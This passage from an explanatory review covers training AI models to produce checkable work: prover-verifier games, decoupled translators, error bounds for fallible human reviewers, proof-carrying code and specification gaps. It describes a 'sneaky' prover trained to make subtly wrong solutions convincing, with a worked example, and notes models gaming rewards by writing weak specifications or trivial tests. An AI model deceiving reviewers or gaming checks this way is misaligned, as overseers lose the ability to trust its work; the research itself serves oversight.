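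| Solution | Verifier's score | Adjusted score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the researchers deliberately gave the unconvincing correct solution a lower reward than the convincing wrong one, which violates the theory's first requirement. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the two roles quickly developed different styles. A verifier could then learn to recognise which role wrote a solution without learning to check the mathematics. Under the reward in the table, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance in the last.

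The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions are added to the verifier's training examples. Both models then start the next round from their original state, so only the examples carry over.

The verifier's size relative to the prover affects how well the training works. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling text that hardly counted as a solution. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they may also have chosen poor settings for these sizes.

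### Whether people could check the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It began solving each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. OpenAI reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

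The main test with people used 75 paid raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers excluded four raters whose verdicts were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of the game, raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems than the original model did.

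But it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

Training on correctness made solutions harder to judge here, but in the experiments by Wen and colleagues it misled people much less than training on approval did. These results are compatible because the two papers measured different things. A model that isn't rewarded for being understood can develop a style of its own that slows readers down, without getting better at making wrong answers look right.

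The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one late solution, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution miscalculates 1150 / 400 as 3.25, rounds this up to four gallons, and concludes that each flatmate owes $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Every other step is sound, so a reader has to do the division to find the mistake.

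In a pilot study, ten raters found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. If the effect is real, the game produces a model that gets better at fooling people as well as one that is easier to check. The researchers suggest using the sneaky model's work to train critics.

The game also requires problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which role the prover has fulfilled. School mathematics problems work well for this, and they were easy even for models of the time.

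### Separating the solution from the explanation

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the prover into two models. Kim and Lee first train a solver to get the right answer, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check.

The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer. The sneaky translator must argue for a wrong answer, and is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept a translation whenever its answer is correct. A solver can therefore get some problems wrong and still produce checkable work on the rest.

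When the solver is right, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for more convincing work. When the solver is wrong, the reward becomes negative for translations with above-average scores, and the most convincing ones get the largest penalty. Without this penalty, training would teach the translator to defend the solver's mistakes.

Kim and Lee tested this on school mathematics with two small models. A Llama model with seven billion parameters was the solver and translator, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion was the verifier.

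| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have lost much accuracy. A translator that copied the answer and wrote nonsense above it would score 57.0%. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people. They did observe that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The comparison may also be unfair to the ordinary game, because the prover in that game could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say this may have been a main cause of its low accuracy.

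The method would be harder to apply to code than to school mathematics, where a program can check that two solutions end in the same number. A translator that rewrote a tangled program more clearly would have to preserve its behaviour on every input, and by Rice's theorem no general procedure can confirm that. Developers could compare the two programs on tests, or leave the original unchanged and have the translator write only an explanation.

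### Reviewers who make mistakes

These games borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, but human reviewers sometimes make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what such a reviewer can still guarantee.

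The reviewer asks for details one at a time and checks each of them. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once she has enough evidence from passed checks. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it. In the simplest case, she needs *k* passed checks. Suppose that each check lets a false claim through with probability at most *ε*, whatever the AI answers and counting her own slips. Suppose also that a true claim passes each check with probability at least *ρ*, which requires the AI to answer properly and the reviewer to check correctly. Then

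probability of accepting a false claim ≤ *ε*ᵏ

probability of accepting a true claim ≥ *ρ*ᵏ

More checks make both numbers smaller, so extra care reduces false acceptance but increases false rejection.

A test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how well this can work. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two tables of numbers (matrices), *A* and *B*, gives a third, *C*. The reviewer picks a random column of zeros and ones, *u*, and checks whether *A*(*Bu*) equals *Cu*, which takes far less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication when the matrices are large. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the check exposes the error at least half the time. If the reviewer overlooks one mismatch in ten, a wrong *C* passes each check at most 55% of the time and passes five checks at most 5% of the time. If a correct *C* passes each check 99% of the time, it passes all five about 95% of the time.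 With ten checks, a wrong *C* passes them all at most 0.3% of the time, and a correct one about 90% of the time.

Random checks are much weaker when a flaw can be confined to one place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, checking one at random misses the problem 95% of the time. She would need 59 such checks to bring her chance of accepting the flawed schedule below 5%, and even if each check were 99% reliable, she would accept a sound schedule only about 55% of the time. Checking all 20 requirements once would be better. Most programs resemble the schedule more than the matrix product, because one bad line can make the whole program fail.

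Splitting up a review can still help if the whole is too much to check at once. Zhang and colleagues give a matrix example, with assumed figures for mental effort, in which five small checks meet error targets that a full multiplication can't meet with the same total effort. But splitting can also introduce errors. They cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

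The main difficulty is finding *ε*, which has to hold for every possible answer, including answers from a model that has learned the reviewer's habits. An error rate measured on ordinary proposals, such as those for code review, can't serve as *ε* because training can raise it. Zhang and colleagues take *ε* as given, and their simulations used a language model instead of a human reviewer. Answers that the reviewing model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest only for some pairs of models.

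### Code that comes with a proof

A computer program can review an argument with almost no mistakes if the author writes the argument in formal logic. George Necula applied this idea to software in 1997 and called it "proof-carrying code". He and colleagues describe it as separating the producer, whom nobody needs to trust, from a small program that checks the producer's certificate.

The receiver first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never read outside its own memory. The producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's computer works out from the program what must be proved, checks that the proof establishes it, and runs the program only if every step is valid. If someone alters the program in transit in a way that affects its safety, the original proof fails the check.

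The binary search Bloch discusses has a faulty midpoint, `(low + high) / 2`. If the policy forbids any sum too large for Java's `int` type, the producer would have to prove that `low + high` never exceeds 2³¹ − 1. That is false for very long lists, so no proof exists and the checker rejects the function. The usual repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`. Since 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high`, the difference can't be larger than `high`, and the result lies between `low` and `high`, so every number fits. Unlike Bentley's proof, this one takes Java's limit into account.

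The proof covers only the policy. A function that never overflows may still return the wrong position in the list.

He and colleagues built a looser version for claims that can't be stated in formal logic. Their system grades each entry in a certificate. An entry with no source counts as "filled", and one that points to an existing line of code counts as "cited". The strongest grade, "witnessed", requires the system to reproduce the event itself by running the code. A model's claim that it has reproduced a crash doesn't earn this grade until the system runs the code and the crash occurs.

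### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, a machine-checked proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous questions in mathematics, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

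The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed within the week, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers could know that the theorem is true without reading 17 million lines.

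People do need to read the statement. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines the hypothesis in a form that amounts to this:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
  s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number `s`, then the real part of `s` is one half. The middle lines exclude the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function has no proper value. A reader also has to confirm that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function and that the proof adds no assumptions. Details such as the type of a number can matter. In Lean, `1 / 2` is 0 for whole numbers because division rounds down, but here it is one half because the real part of `s` is a real number.

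The reader has to read a few lines and the definitions behind them, however long the proof is. The proof can be checked, but it isn't necessarily easy to follow, and a certificate that the hypothesis is true gives little help to a mathematician who wants to know why.

### Whether the statement says what was wanted

Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone proved it. For a new piece of software, somebody has to write the statement, and it can be wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts a list and gives this specification for its output:

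out[*i*] ≤ out[*i* + 1] for every position *i* that has a successor

If a developer specifies only that a function's output must be sorted by date, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a checker would accept the proof. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same records as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the specification doesn't cover how fast the function must be, or whether two records with the same date should stay in their original order.

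Zhang and colleagues note the same gap in a system that turns informal mathematical proofs into formal ones, since the formal theorem may not match the original claim. The gap would probably widen if developers trained a model to write programs with proofs and also let it write the specifications. The model could earn the reward most easily by writing a weak specification and proving that its program meets it, much as the ordinarily trained agent in the MONA experiments wrote trivial tests for itself. Someone other than the model should therefore write the specification, or at least review it.

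Reviewers judge the specification by reading it, which has the usual weaknesses. If a specification for aircraft fuel reserves swapped the times for jet and piston aircraft, a program could be correctly proved to meet it and still calculate the wrong amount of fuel. Most of Zietsman's reviewers missed that swap in a short function, and there is no reason to expect them to notice it in a specification. However, a specification is often shorter than the program, so reviewers have less to read.

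### Code, plans and experiments

Few researchers seem to have trained models to write checkable proposals of the kinds AI agents make. The games described above used school mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues wanted to extend theirs to code but report no results on programs. They cite a 2024 project on breaking contest programs into parts to help people. Zhang and colleagues describe "self-proving models", which learn to satisfy a fixed, hand-written checker that sends them queries about each answer. No one appears to have published a prover-verifier game for plans or experiment designs.

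The easiest next step would be to apply this training to planning problems with complete rules. The program VAL can correctly check any Blocksworld plan with very little computation, so researchers could train a helpful planner, a sneaky planner and a weaker reader in the same way. They could then test whether people find the helpful planner's plans easier to check, for instance because it writes out the state after each step.

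For code, tests would have to replace known answers, and many tests are faulty. If a test rejects a working program, the game counts that program as a success for the sneaky prover and trains the verifier to mark working code as wrong. If a test misses a bug, the game rewards the helpful prover for a wrong program that convinces the verifier, which is the behavior the game is meant to prevent.

Experiments would be harder still, because checking a forecast means running the experiment, and training needs results for thousands of proposals. To run fewer experiments, researchers could replace most of the real results with a model's forecasts, as Lin and colleagues did, but the sneaky prover could then succeed by exploiting the forecaster's errors. A narrower game could cover only whether a design can test its hypothesis. Researchers could plant flaws in sound designs, as Ho and colleagues did,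 so that they know the right answer without running anything. Models already catch the obvious planted flaws, so the sneaky prover would have to learn to plant subtler ones.
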